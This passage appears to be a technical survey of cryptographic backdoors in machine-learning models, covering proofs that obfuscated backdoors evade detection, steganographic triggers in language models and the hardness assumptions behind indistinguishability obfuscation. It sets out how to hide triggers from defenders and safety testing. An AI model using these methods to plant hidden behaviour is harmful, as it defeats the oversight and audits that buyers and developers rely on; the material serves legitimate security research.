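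For n-bit inputs, this takes 2n replacements, and each adds at most the advantage that someone could have against the generator, so at n = 128 the total is at most 256 times that advantage. If nobody within the time limit can beat the generator with an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, nobody with slightly less time can beat the puncturing with an advantage above 2⁻⁹². The punctured key contains 128 seeds of 128 bits each, or 2 kilobytes, while a table of all the outputs would need 2¹²⁸ entries.

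The punctured key reveals which leaf is missing, since the positions of its seeds trace the path to that leaf. This does no harm here, because the defender gets the trigger anyway, though it would be a serious leak in many other uses of cryptography. The backdoor game also needs only one output bit, so the attacker keeps the first bit of each leaf and discards the rest.

### The attack

Write C_K for the circuit that computes this one-bit PRF with the key K. The attacker plays the game as follows:

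1. They choose K at random, pad C_K with idle gates and obfuscate it. The result, f = iO(C_K), is the original function. The distribution D is uniform.
2. The referee draws the trigger t and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker computes the true bit C_K(t) and the punctured key K{t}. They build a circuit that outputs 1 − C_K(t) on t and uses K{t} on every other input. The obfuscation of this circuit is the backdoored function g.

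In the 3-bit example, suppose t is 101 and C_K outputs 0 on it. Before obfuscation, the backdoored circuit contains the seeds for 0, 11 and 100, and an instruction to output 1 on 101. It agrees with C_K on the other seven inputs.

The attacker runs in polynomial time, so they need no more computing power than the defender. The rules allow them to know the defence, but they don't need to. The same attack defeats a defender who takes n² steps and one who takes n¹⁰⁰ steps when n is large enough.

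(The game asks the attacker to commit to a particular f, and here they pick one at random. This makes no difference. If a defender wins 50.1% of games on average over all the random choices, there must be some choice of f against which they win at most 50.1%, and an attacker who knows the defence can use it.)

The proof also uses a circuit, f′, that nobody builds during the game. It is the obfuscation of a circuit that contains the punctured key and the true bit for t.

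| Circuit | Contents before obfuscation | Output on t |
|---|---|---|
| f | full key K, with padding | C_K(t) |
| f′ | punctured key K{t} and the true bit | C_K(t) |
| g | punctured key K{t} and the flipped bit | 1 − C_K(t) |

The circuits f and f′ compute the same function with different code. The code of f′ differs from that of g in only one bit.

### Why the defender can't tell

On heads, the defender gets f and a fresh random input x. On tails, they get g and t. Their chance of winning is

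1/2 + 1/2 × (Pr[accept (f, x)] − Pr[accept (g, t)]).

They can beat a coin toss noticeably only if they accept one pair noticeably more often than the other. The proof is a hybrid argument that gets from one pair to the other in three steps:

(f, x) → (f, t) → (f′, t) → (g, t).

Replacing (f, x) with (f, t) leaves the distribution exactly the same, and this step needs no assumption. The attacker fixes f before the referee draws the trigger t, so t, like x, is a random input independent of f. Even a defender with unlimited time therefore can't tell the two pairs apart. The step would fail if the attacker could choose f after seeing t.

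The step from (f, t) to (f′, t) relies on iO. The circuits behind f and f′ give the same output on every input, so if they are also the same size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable by the definition of iO.

The attack pads C_K to the size of the punctured circuit behind f′. When n = 128, C_K contains a 128-bit key, while the punctured circuit contains 16,384 bits of seeds, a copy of t and the gates that compare the input with t. Without padding, the obfuscation of the larger circuit could well be longer, and a defender could catch the backdoor from the file's length. The attacker has to pad C_K before the referee draws t, but can do so because the punctured circuit is the same size for every t.

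In the basic definition of iO, the examiner sees only the obfuscated circuit, but the defender also knows t. Christiano and colleagues therefore use a version of the definition from Sahai and Waters, in which whoever produces the two circuits may also pass information to the examiner, in this case t.

Going from (f′, t) to (g, t) flips the bit at the trigger, and this is the only step that changes the function's behaviour. It relies on the puncturable PRF, and therefore on one-way functions. Suppose an efficient defender accepts (f′, t) 60% of the time and (g, t) 50% of the time. Someone could use this defender to break the PRF. They receive t, the punctured key and a bit b, which is either the PRF's true output on t or a random bit. They build a circuit that outputs b on t and uses the punctured key elsewhere, obfuscate it, and run the defender on the result.

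If b is the true output, they have built f′, and the defender accepts 60% of the time. If b comes from a coin toss, it is right half the time, so they have built f′ or g with equal probability, and the defender accepts 55% of the time. They could use this difference of 5 percentage points to tell whether b was the true output, which contradicts the second property of puncturing. An efficient defender's advantage in telling f′ from g is therefore at most twice the advantage someone could have against the PRF, which is negligible.

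To anyone without the full key, the true bit looks like a fair coin toss. Turning a fair coin over after it lands still leaves heads and tails equally likely, so the flipped bit looks like a fair toss too. The defender therefore has no reason to find the flipped bit more suspicious than the true one.

The argument for the flipped bit needs the intermediate circuit f′ between f and g. The person who receives the bit b has the punctured key but not K, so they can build f′ and g but not f. Comparing f with g directly would require K, which would reveal the bit at t. The obfuscator must also be efficient, because the person who receives b has to run it.

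Together, these steps show that an efficient defender wins with probability at most 1/2 + μ₁/2 + μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the best advantages any efficient algorithm has against iO and the punctured PRF, respectively. If both were 2⁻⁶⁰, the defender's probability of winning would exceed 1/2 by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Sahai and Waters had combined iO with puncturable PRFs in 2014 for a more benign purpose, turning secret-key encryption into public-key encryption. Their public key is an obfuscated program that contains a secret key and uses it to encrypt messages. The security proof also punctures that key at a point whose output an attacker would like to know.

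### What the defender could try

The defender has the complete circuit and the input on which it misbehaves, and knows how the attack works.

A defender can run the circuit on the suspect input and get a 0 or a 1. This was enough to detect the secret trigger in the constant-0 function, because a 1 was always wrong. But a PRF's correct output is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the output alone doesn't show whether the input is a trigger.

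A defender can look for code that treats the suspect input differently. This worked against the class of random functions with one special input, because the description listed that input. It fails here because f is indistinguishable from f′, which also has a special case for t but outputs the correct bit there. A test for special cases that gave different results on f and f′ would break iO.

A defender can run the circuit on inputs near t, such as all those that differ from it in one bit. But f and g agree on all of these inputs, and the outputs look like independent coin tosses that contain no usable information about the output on t.

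A defender can record which gates switch on as the circuit processes the suspect input and compare the pattern with those for random inputs. The decision-tree defence used the depth of a leaf in a similar way. Any such comparison that runs in polynomial time is an efficient algorithm applied to the circuit and the input, so the theorem covers it. The same is true of any other polynomial-time method, including those that nobody has invented yet and those that use a trained neural network to inspect the circuit.

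Giving the defender more labelled inputs in the game doesn't help either, because they can already produce such samples by running the circuit on random inputs.

### A worst case, not a typical circuit

The theorem rules out any efficient method that protects every polynomial-size circuit against every attacker. The proof gives a hard case only for obfuscated PRFs, so the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker can hide a backdoor in every circuit, or even in a typical one.

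Larger classes also have no efficient defender, because an attacker can still choose the same f and g. Smaller classes may have one. Polynomial-size decision trees do under the uniform distribution, and the attack doesn't apply to them because its f and g are not small decision trees. The uniform distribution alone wouldn't protect the larger class of circuits, since the attack already uses it.

The Alignment Research Center describes the attack as a worst-case construction and thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured PRF. The theorem therefore applies most directly to an attacker who builds the model on purpose, like the consultancy in the loan example.

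The backdoor changes the decision on only one exact application, and changing a single bit of that application stops it from triggering the backdoor. The definition of puncturing that Christiano and colleagues use allows several points, so an attacker could plant several triggers in the same way. But the circuit has to store seeds for each trigger, and a polynomial-size circuit has room for only polynomially many. This construction doesn't give the consultancy a general way to turn any application into an approved one.

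### The original has to be unpredictable

However good the obfuscation, the attack fails if the defender can predict the original's output on the trigger.

Suppose that the original is the conjunction x₃ AND NOT x₇ on 128-bit inputs. The attacker obfuscates it, then builds a second circuit that gives the opposite answer on t and obfuscates that as well. The defender may be unable to read either circuit, but if they know that the original is a conjunction, they can work out which one by testing. They run the circuit they have on 400 random inputs and keep the hundred or so on which it outputs 1. They then list all 256 possible conditions on single bits, such as "x₅ is 1" or "x₅ is 0", and strike out every condition that any of the kept inputs violates. Almost certainly, only "x₃ is 1" and "x₇ is 0" remain. The defender can then work out what the original outputs on t and compare it with what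 their circuit outputs.

No obfuscator can prevent this, because obfuscation must preserve the circuit's behaviour, and here the defender can work out the answer from the behaviour on ordinary inputs. The same is true of every efficiently PAC learnable class, where the learning-based defence wins however well the attacker has hidden the code.

PRFs are at the other extreme. Bogdanov and Rosen begin their survey with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict the next reply from the earlier ones. The modern definition of a PRF guarantees this kind of unpredictability. Suppose a learner could study examples of a one-bit PRF and then predict its output on a new random input 60% of the time. On a truly random function, the same learner would be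 right only 50% of the time, because the new output is independent of the examples. Checking the learner's prediction would therefore distinguish the PRF from a random function, which the definition rules out.

Kaneko describes the same gap between information and computing time for attackers who plant backdoors through poisoned training data. If the class of possible trigger rules has polynomial VC dimension, a polynomial number of labelled examples is enough to reconstruct the rule. Reconstructing it in polynomial time also requires the class to be efficiently learnable, and classes rich enough to represent one-way functions are not. The attacker in the theorem writes the circuit directly, so they can use a function that is hard to learn.

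Most models that people want to use are harder to learn than a short conjunction and easier to learn than a PRF. Suppose the bank can train a new loan model on the old model's decisions, and the copy agrees with the original on 97% of applicants. If the trigger is a random applicant who isn't in the training sample, comparing the suspect model with the copy wins the game about 97% of the time. The remaining 3% may be borderline cases in which small details of training decide the outcome, and a consultancy that picked its own trigger could look for one of these.

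The function in the proof is entirely unpredictable, so it would not be useful for a practical task such as making loan decisions. The theorem leaves open how much unpredictability an attacker can find in, or add to, a useful model.

### One short secret

A defender who had the full key K would catch the backdoor with one evaluation of the PRF and no chance of error. They would compute C_K on the suspect input and compare the result with the circuit's output. The two agree if the circuit is f, and differ if it is g and the input is the trigger. With n = 128, the attacker's advantage depends entirely on keeping 128 bits secret.

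The key K helps the defender because it is a compact copy of the original function. The punctured key is almost the same copy, but it lacks the one output the defender needs. In the proof, the adversary attacking the PRF has the punctured key and still can't tell the true bit from the flipped one.

On heads, the defender has a circuit that the attacker built from K, but the proof also shows that they can't efficiently recover K from it. If an efficient method could extract K from f, it would have to work about equally well on f′ and g, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from f. Anyone with only the punctured key can guess the bit at t and build a circuit that is either f′ or g. They could then extract K from that circuit and compute the missing output, which would contradict the security of the puncturing.

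The secret also has to stay out of any records the defender can see. In the game, the defender sees the finished circuit but gets no information about how the attacker made it. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender gets some of this information, such as a model's training history, to see whether it would make an efficient defence possible.

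## How does obfuscation hide a backdoor in a neural network or a language model?

Christiano and colleagues put their backdoor in a pseudorandom function, which would be useless as a loan model, for example. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in a useful model has to settle for a weaker guarantee that covers only static detection, where the defender gets the whole model but never sees a trigger. Under the same two assumptions, iO and one-way functions, an attacker can defeat static detection for any neural network, provided that honest firms obfuscate their networks too.

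### A model that knows only its training data

An earlier use of iO in machine learning was to disguise a model that had learned nothing. In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) imagine a drug company that publishes a study comparing drugs A and B, along with a model that predicts which drug suits which patient. The model fits all the data in the study, but the company has designed it to recommend the wrong drug to future patients from one subpopulation, hoping to sell them drug C. Doctors could expose the model with a new trial, but trials are expensive.

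In the formal version, the attacker's model matches the true function on every training example. With equal probability, it either matches on all other inputs too or is right on exactly half of all inputs. If efficient iO and a certain type of digital signature exist, no efficient tester who has the model and the training data can tell which kind of model it is with accuracy above 2/3.

A digital signature is a code for a message that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. Here, signatures represent the difficulty of collecting data. Each valid input contains a random string and signatures on many short hashes (scrambled summaries) of that string, so testers can recognise a valid input but can't make a new one.

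The true function outputs 1 on every valid input. The impostor outputs 1 on half of the valid inputs, including all the training inputs, and 0 on the rest. The attacker tosses a coin to choose which function to obfuscate.

The two programs differ on a huge number of inputs, so the definition of iO doesn't apply to them directly. The proof disables inputs a few at a time, by making a program output "nothing" on every input that contains a particular signature S. If a tester could notice this change, someone who didn't know S could use the tester to forge S one bit at a time. To find the first bit, they write a program that outputs "nothing" on inputs containing S if S begins with 0, and is otherwise unchanged. They can write it without knowing S because every affected input contains S, and the program can check the signature with the public key and read its first bit. By iO, the obfuscated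 program looks like the disabled version if S begins with 0 and like the unchanged version if S begins with 1, so the tester's answer reveals the bit.

With 1,000 training examples and 128-bit strings, the proof uses 12-bit hashes and takes at most 128 × 4,096 (about half a million) steps for each program. After these steps, a program responds only to inputs whose 128 hashes all match hashes from the training data. A given string outside the training data matches on all 128 with probability at most (1/4)¹²⁸, so almost certainly only the training inputs still get a response. Both programs output 1 on the training inputs and "nothing" on all others, so iO makes them indistinguishable.

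Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no cryptographic assumptions. For any fixed exponent c, an attacker can fool every tester limited to about nᶜ steps, provided the attacker may use more computing time than the tester.

The impostor model goes undetected only while nobody has fresh data to test it on. It is right about each new patient only half the time, so testing it on ten would expose it with probability above 99.9%. The bank in the loan example can test its model on thousands of past applications, so the consultancy needs a model that is wrong far less often.

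### The honest obfuscated pipeline

Kalavasis and colleagues change the model only on inputs that contain a secret. They start from a firm that obfuscates its models before releasing them, and call its procedure the "honest obfuscated pipeline":

1. Train a neural network by any method.
2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit.
3. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network, and deliver that.

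A dishonest firm follows the same procedure but adds a hidden switch to the circuit between steps 2 and 3. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no efficient defender, even one with the full architecture and all the weights, can tell an honest firm's network from a dishonest firm's.

The conversions in steps 2 and 4 introduce small errors, because a network works with real numbers and a circuit with bits. Suppose the network takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The circuit receives each number rounded down to k binary digits, which changes it by at most 2⁻ᵏ. The steeper the network is, the more this can change the score. If the network is L-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every input by at most d changes the output by at most L × d, then the circuit's score is within L/2ᵏ of the network's.

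With L = 100 and k = 30, this error is at most one in ten million. A network a thousand times steeper needs ten more digits for the same accuracy. The circuit's size is polynomial in n, k and the size of the network.

Converting back is harder. The new network uses ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), so its output changes continuously with its input. Extracting binary digits isn't continuous, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 as a number passes 0.5. The network must therefore get some digits wrong near these jumps.

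Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a method adapted from earlier work on arithmetic circuits. The network makes 2n + 1 copies of the input and shifts each copy up slightly more than the one before, with no shift larger than half of the smallest unit, 2⁻ᵏ. Each of the n numbers comes too close to a boundary in at most one copy, so at most n copies give wrong digits and at least n + 1 give correct ones. The network runs the circuit on all the copies and outputs the median score. Because most copies are correct, the median lies between two scores from correct copies. For an application with 20 numbers, the network runs the circuit 41 times.

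The whole round trip changes an honest network's score by at most 7L/2ᵏ, which is less than one millionth in the example. If the bank approves applications that score above 0.5, only those that score almost exactly 0.5 could get a different decision.

This bound assumes that nearby inputs get similar scores. A circuit with a backdoor violates this assumption at its triggers, which the paper's proof does not account for. The gap is easy to close if the attacker chooses triggers whose numbers have exactly k binary digits. All the copies except the unshifted one then round down to the trigger itself, so the median is the score the attacker wants.

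### The hidden switch

The switch is in the least significant digits of the input. The attacker picks a secret random seed s of λ bits and computes t = G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input. The circuit stores t but not s. On each application, it reads λ bits from the low-order digits, applies G to them, and compares the result with t. If they match, it outputs the score the attacker wants, such as a clear approval. Otherwise it runs the honest circuit. (The full construction also checks a signature.)

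The consultancy can get an application approved by replacing the low-order digits of the applicant's numbers with s. If the first 20 binary digits of each number stay the same, a salary on a scale from zero to a million dollars changes by less than a dollar. This backdoor works for every customer, unlike the one in the pseudorandom function, which worked on one exact input.

The input needs room for the secret, though. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take 640 bits, or 32 extra binary digits in each of 20 numbers. The salary would have to be recorded to within a billionth of a dollar, and a real form probably rounds it to the nearest cent. Images have much more room. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so changing the last bit of a few hundred of them is enough.

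### Why nobody can find the switch

The proof is the same as for the constant-0 circuit with a secret trigger, except that the honest circuit replaces the constant. If the generator is secure, no efficient defender notices when a truly random string r of 2λ bits replaces t = G(s). The probability that any seed produces r is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 in 10³⁹ for λ = 128, so almost certainly no input can activate the switch. The circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, and iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

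A defender's advantage in telling the two firms' networks apart is therefore at most

μ_G + μ_iO + 2^(−λ),

where μ_G and μ_iO are the best advantages that any efficient algorithm has against the generator and the obfuscator. The final conversion to a network doesn't help the defender, because it is a public procedure that they could have run on the obfuscated circuit themselves.

Since iO needs circuits of equal size, an honest firm must pad its circuit with as many idle gates as the switch would take up.

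This attack works even when the defender can predict the honest model's output, unlike the attack on runtime detection. Suppose the honest model is x₃ AND NOT x₇, which a defender can learn from a few hundred examples. The defender then knows the correct answer for every input but still can't find an input on which the backdoored model gives a different one. If the consultancy's customer submits a trigger, however, the defender can catch the backdoor by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. For models that are harder to learn, scrambling the low-order digits of a suspect application and running it again would provide a similar check.

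### Why a hard puzzle would not do

The switch could apparently use any problem that is hard to solve. Kalavasis and colleagues consider satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has such a solution is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. The dishonest firm could include a formula with a solution and use the solution as its trigger, while the honest firm would include a formula without one.

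NP-completeness, however, concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some formula, but different algorithms may fail on different formulas. The firm needs formulas on which every efficient algorithm fails. No single formula has this property, because if it has a solution y, a trivial algorithm with y written into it can check y and find the backdoor.

The firm would therefore have to choose its formula at random from a distribution on which SAT is hard on average, and know the solution. Nobody has shown that the worst-case hardness of SAT implies that such a distribution exists. A pseudorandom generator gives the attacker random puzzles with known solutions. By definition, no efficient algorithm can tell these puzzles from random strings, which almost never have solutions.

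### Keeping customers from reselling the trigger

If the backdoor uses only the generator, the first customer who receives an edited application can read the seed in its low-order digits, copy it into other people's applications and sell approvals too.

Digital signatures prevent this. The consultancy creates a key pair and puts the public key into the circuit. For each customer, it signs the high-order digits of the application, which carry the real information, and writes the seed and the signature into the low-order digits. The switch fires only if the seed is correct and the signature matches. If a customer copies the low-order digits into another application, the signature doesn't match that application's high-order digits, and the circuit returns the honest decision.

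This property is called non-replicability. Goldwasser and co-authors defined it in their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors by comparing two people who try to produce a new trigger. One has only the model, while the other can also request triggers for applications of their choice, as many as time allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second person's chance of success exceeds the first's by at most a negligible amount.

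Signatures need no new assumption, since cryptographers can build them from one-way functions. In the construction as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, the circuit only checks signatures, so it needs only the public key. They nevertheless write that obfuscation is essential here because the signing key would otherwise be visible in the network. Someone who broke the obfuscation would learn that the model had a backdoor, but would find neither the seed nor the signing key.

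### Language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its input has no low-order digits in which to hide the seed. Kalavasis and colleagues hide it in the wording of the prompt instead.

The delivered model contains two language models, an honest one that answers ordinary prompts and a malicious one that answers prompts containing the seed. The malicious model could, for example, help a customer manipulate an airline's ticket prices or a student change their academic record.

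The seed gets into the prompt through steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. A steganographic function σ takes a prompt x and a secret string m and returns an altered prompt σ(x, m). A matching decoder σ⁻¹ recovers the secret:

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every prompt x and every m.

The attacker builds the circuit from both models and the same switch as before. The circuit runs the decoder on each prompt, applies G to the result and compares G's output with t. The attacker then obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a language model. Since tokens are discrete, the conversions need no rounding.

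By the resulting theorem, if iO, one-way functions and a steganographic function exist, the attacker can build the model in polynomial time, no efficient defender can tell it from an honest obfuscated model, and it gives exactly the malicious model's output on a prompt with the hidden seed. The proof of undetectability above still applies because it doesn't depend on what the circuit does after the switch is triggered.

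The theorem doesn't guarantee that the altered prompt keeps its meaning or looks natural. The definition of σ requires only that the decoder recover the secret, so a function that throws the prompt away and writes out the seed would satisfy it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the construction of a good steganographic function outside the scope of their paper. They illustrate the idea with typos, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. Encoding a random 128-bit seed this way would take 128 words, with about 64 of them misspelled, which any reader would notice. An attacker would do better with synonyms or small changes of phrasing, but the theorem doesn't show how well these can work.

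The language-model backdoor also lacks non-replicability, so anyone who sees one triggering prompt and knows the decoder can reuse the seed. In the loan example, the consultancy signs the high-order digits and stores the signature in the low-order ones, so the signature doesn't change the message it signs. In text, hiding a signature changes the words, and it isn't clear which part of the prompt to sign. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore omit signatures and leave the problem for future work.

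A language model also needs more padding than a classifier. In a classifier, the malicious part is a fixed score, so the honest firm needs only enough idle gates to match the switch. With a language model, the firm must also add enough gates to match the malicious model, which makes the honest circuit about twice as large if that model is separate and similar in size to the honest one.

### The obfuscation itself is visible

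The theorems compare a backdoored obfuscated model only with an honest obfuscated model. A defender could easily tell an obfuscated model from an ordinary trained network, because the obfuscated one simulates a circuit gate by gate and has extra parts that extract binary digits and take medians. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than the networks people normally train.

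A bank could therefore refuse any obfuscated model. It wouldn't know whether the model had a backdoor, but it wouldn't need to.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate. Someone with a model's weights can copy its design, reuse parts of it for other tasks and sometimes recover private training data. Many companies therefore keep the weights of their best language models secret and only let users query them. With obfuscation, they could hand over the model without revealing how it works, and customers would cover the cost of running it. The paper compares this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

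This reply shows that obfuscation wouldn't prove bad intent, but it is less convincing about what obfuscation can do. Kalavasis and colleagues write that an obfuscated model would reveal no more than its answers to queries do. That is the virtual black box property, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible for programs in general. iO guarantees only that the model reveals as little as any obfuscated version of similar size would. It also doesn't stop privacy attacks that use only the model's answers, as Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge.

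The reply also leaves out the buyer's interests. A bank worried about backdoors has reason to insist on readable weights, and it could protect the seller's secrets by contract or let an independent auditor inspect the model. Honest sellers would then no longer deliver obfuscated models, so delivering one would arouse suspicion. If the seller refuses and keeps the model on its own servers, the bank has only black-box access, and Goldwasser and co-authors had already shown how to hide a backdoor in any model from customers with only that access.

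Hardly anyone obfuscates neural networks this way yet, because iO is far too slow for real models. The result is therefore best understood as a warning that if buyers came to accept obfuscated networks as normal, they would lose any general way to check them for backdoors.

### Backdoors that are visible but impossible to trigger

An attacker who accepts that a defender may notice the backdoor can drop the requirement that honest models be obfuscated. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) takes this approach. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) describes the construction as putting a cryptographic function directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, so that no efficient adversary can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with white-box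 access. But the construction isn't fully undetectable, so a defender may be able to tell from the weights that something is there.

Without obfuscation, anyone who read the circuit for Kalavasis and colleagues' switch would see that it applies the generator G to some input bits and compares the output with a stored string t. They would know there was a backdoor, but to use it they would have to find a seed that produces t, which the generator's security rules out.

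The guarantees differ in what the defender holds and what they are trying to do:

| Construction | What the defender has | What no efficient defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Draguns and co-authors | The weights of a language model | Find a trigger |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The weights of an obfuscated model | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | An obfuscated circuit and one suspect input | Tell whether that input is a trigger |

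An unelicitable backdoor mainly threatens safety testing. Companies often test a language model by trying many prompts or by searching automatically for prompts that cause bad behaviour, but neither method will find the trigger. A defender who studies the weights may still notice the cryptographic component and reject the model.

The attacker must be able to edit the weights, as a supplier can. An attacker who can only poison the training labels gains nothing from a secret key, because the key can then affect the weights only through those labels, and Kaneko's limit on poisoning applies.

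### Backdoors without obfuscated honest models

Several groups have since tried to hide backdoors in more ordinary networks. Each group still has to specify which clean models the backdoored ones should resemble.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with an already trained image classifier. They add a small signal to the weights of its last few layers, in a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and cover it with random noise. Under a standard hardness assumption about finding such directions, no efficient defender can reliably tell the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only noise added. The attack worked on more than 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs. Three existing detectors did little better than chance across nine combinations of network and dataset.

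The honest model here is the trained classifier plus noise. Choudhary and colleagues justify this by showing that, under a condition on how confidently the classifier decides, the noise doesn't change any of its answers. A fair detector shouldn't reject a harmless model, so it shouldn't reject the noisy one. But Eggen and colleagues object that normal training doesn't produce weights with this added noise. As with obfuscation, a buyer could ask why the noise is there. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice a loss near 8.5 points.

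Eggen and colleagues instead use ordinary training as their reference. Any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must represent the difference somewhere in its internal activations. Their attack finds a direction in those activations that separates two classes, strengthens it in an extra layer, and merges that layer into the output layer so that the architecture stays the same. A small, optimised change to an image then switches its classification from one class to the other. The backdoor survived five standard defences, except when they damaged the model so much that it became unusable. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that a defender without a clean copy of the model can't feasibly detect the change.

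Bogdanov and colleagues prove their result for a fairly natural honest model, but their backdoor is of a different kind. Their networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m, a technique engineers already use to shrink data. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

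The attacker first picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws the random layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the network's output. Under standard assumptions from lattice cryptography, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

This backdoor is hidden even from defenders with unlimited computing time. If the layer compresses n inputs into m outputs, their advantage in telling the two kinds of network apart is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and a hundred outputs, that is roughly 1%. This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient defender can achieve nearly as much.

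The owner of z could use it to prove that they trained the model, since nobody else could produce such a vector. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two different inputs as the same. But z doesn't provide what the consultancy wanted in the loan example, a small edit that turns any rejected application into an approved one.

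## What assumptions does obfuscation rest on, and have they held?

Christiano and colleagues' theorem and Kalavasis and colleagues' neural-network backdoors both assume that efficient iO exists, which nobody has proved. A proof that covered one-way functions as well would settle whether P equals NP, so cryptographers instead build an obfuscator and prove that anyone who breaks it could also solve some other problem. The obfuscator is then about as trustworthy as the belief that the other problem is hard, and that belief depends on how long and how seriously people have tried to solve it.

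### Twenty years of candidates

Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001, but the first candidate construction came in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which hide numbers but let a user add them, multiply up to a fixed number of them together, and test whether the result is zero. The obfuscator wrote the program as a long list of matrices and hid their entries. To run the program, the user multiplied the matrices that matched their input and applied the zero test.

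The zero test was the weak point. Random noise covered each hidden number, and when a result was zero, only a combination of the noise terms was left. Attackers who collected enough of these leftovers could solve for the secrets, which cryptographers call a zeroizing attack.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022), a survey, describes repeated cycles of attack and repair in this period. Most constructions had no proof from any simple assumption, and others relied on an assumption invented for the purpose. Heuristic methods, which had no proofs, also failed in a 2021 contest, where participants broke all 97 submissions before it ended.

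Researchers then tried to lower the degree of the maps, which is how many hidden numbers a user must be able to multiply together. They got it down to 3, but attackers had already found flaws in the only candidates for degree-3 maps. Degree-2 maps, called pairings, come from certain elliptic curves, and cryptographers had used them for years. Pairings alone were not enough, so several groups combined them with new kinds of pseudorandom generator, some of which attackers also broke.

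The turning point was *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021), which based iO on four problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0* (2022), by the same researchers, dropped one of the four, learning with errors (LWE). The remaining assumptions concern noisy linear equations over a large field (LPN), pairings (DLIN), and very simple pseudorandom generators (PRGs in NC0).

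### The hard problems

Here are four equations in two unknowns, where all arithmetic is modulo 97:

- 3a + 7b = 2
- 10a + 4b = 1
- 20a + 31b = 33
- 8a + 50b = 58

The secret is a = 5 and b = 12, and the third equation is wrong, because its right-hand side should be 84. With two unknowns, anyone can solve the equations in pairs and keep the solution that fits most of them. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the same problem with many unknowns. With ℓ unknowns, a fraction 1/ℓ^δ of the right-hand sides get a random error, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

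Suppose there are ℓ = 10,000 unknowns and 1% of the equations are wrong (δ = 1/2). A solver needs about 10,000 correct equations, and the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Faster methods exist, but every known attack's running time still grows at least as fast as 2 to the power ℓ^(1−δ), up to a constant factor. The formal assumption is that no efficient algorithm can even tell the noisy right-hand sides from random numbers. The underlying problem of decoding random linear codes dates back to the 1950s.

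(LWE uses a different kind of noise. In LWE, every right-hand side is slightly off, so the 84 might become 85. In LPN, most are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.)

The pairing problem is the decision linear assumption (DLIN), which Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced in 2004. It uses a group whose elements are the powers of a generator g, with exponents modulo a large prime p. Computing g^x from x is easy, but recovering x from g^x, the discrete logarithm problem, seems hard in a suitable elliptic-curve group. A pairing takes g^a and g^b and returns h^(ab), where h generates a second group. This multiplies the two hidden exponents, but the result can't go back into the pairing to be multiplied again.

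DLIN is the assumption that no efficient examiner who sees g, g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys), for random x, y, r and s, can tell g^(r+s) from a random element g^z. For example, let the group have order p = 11, and let x = 2, y = 3, r = 4 and s = 5. The examiner sees g, g², g³, g⁸ and g⁴ (since 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11), and then either g⁹ or a random power of g. Someone who could read the exponents would divide 8 by 2 and 4 by 3 modulo 11 to get 4 and 5, then check whether the last exponent is their sum, 9.

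The pairing doesn't help the examiner do this. Without division, the test is whether

x · y · z = y · (xr) + x · (ys),

and the left-hand side multiplies three hidden numbers, while a pairing multiplies only two.

The last ingredient is a pseudorandom generator in which every output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Goldreich proposed generators of this type about twenty years before the iO result. One much-studied rule picks five seed bits for each output bit and computes

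x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR (x₄ AND x₅).

If the five bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the output bit is 1. A fixed public list determines which five seed bits each output bit uses. Without the AND, the outputs would be linear equations in the seed, and anyone could solve them. The generator also has to stretch an n-bit seed to n^(1+τ) bits for some τ > 0. With τ = 0.1, a 10,000-bit seed gives about 25,000 bits.

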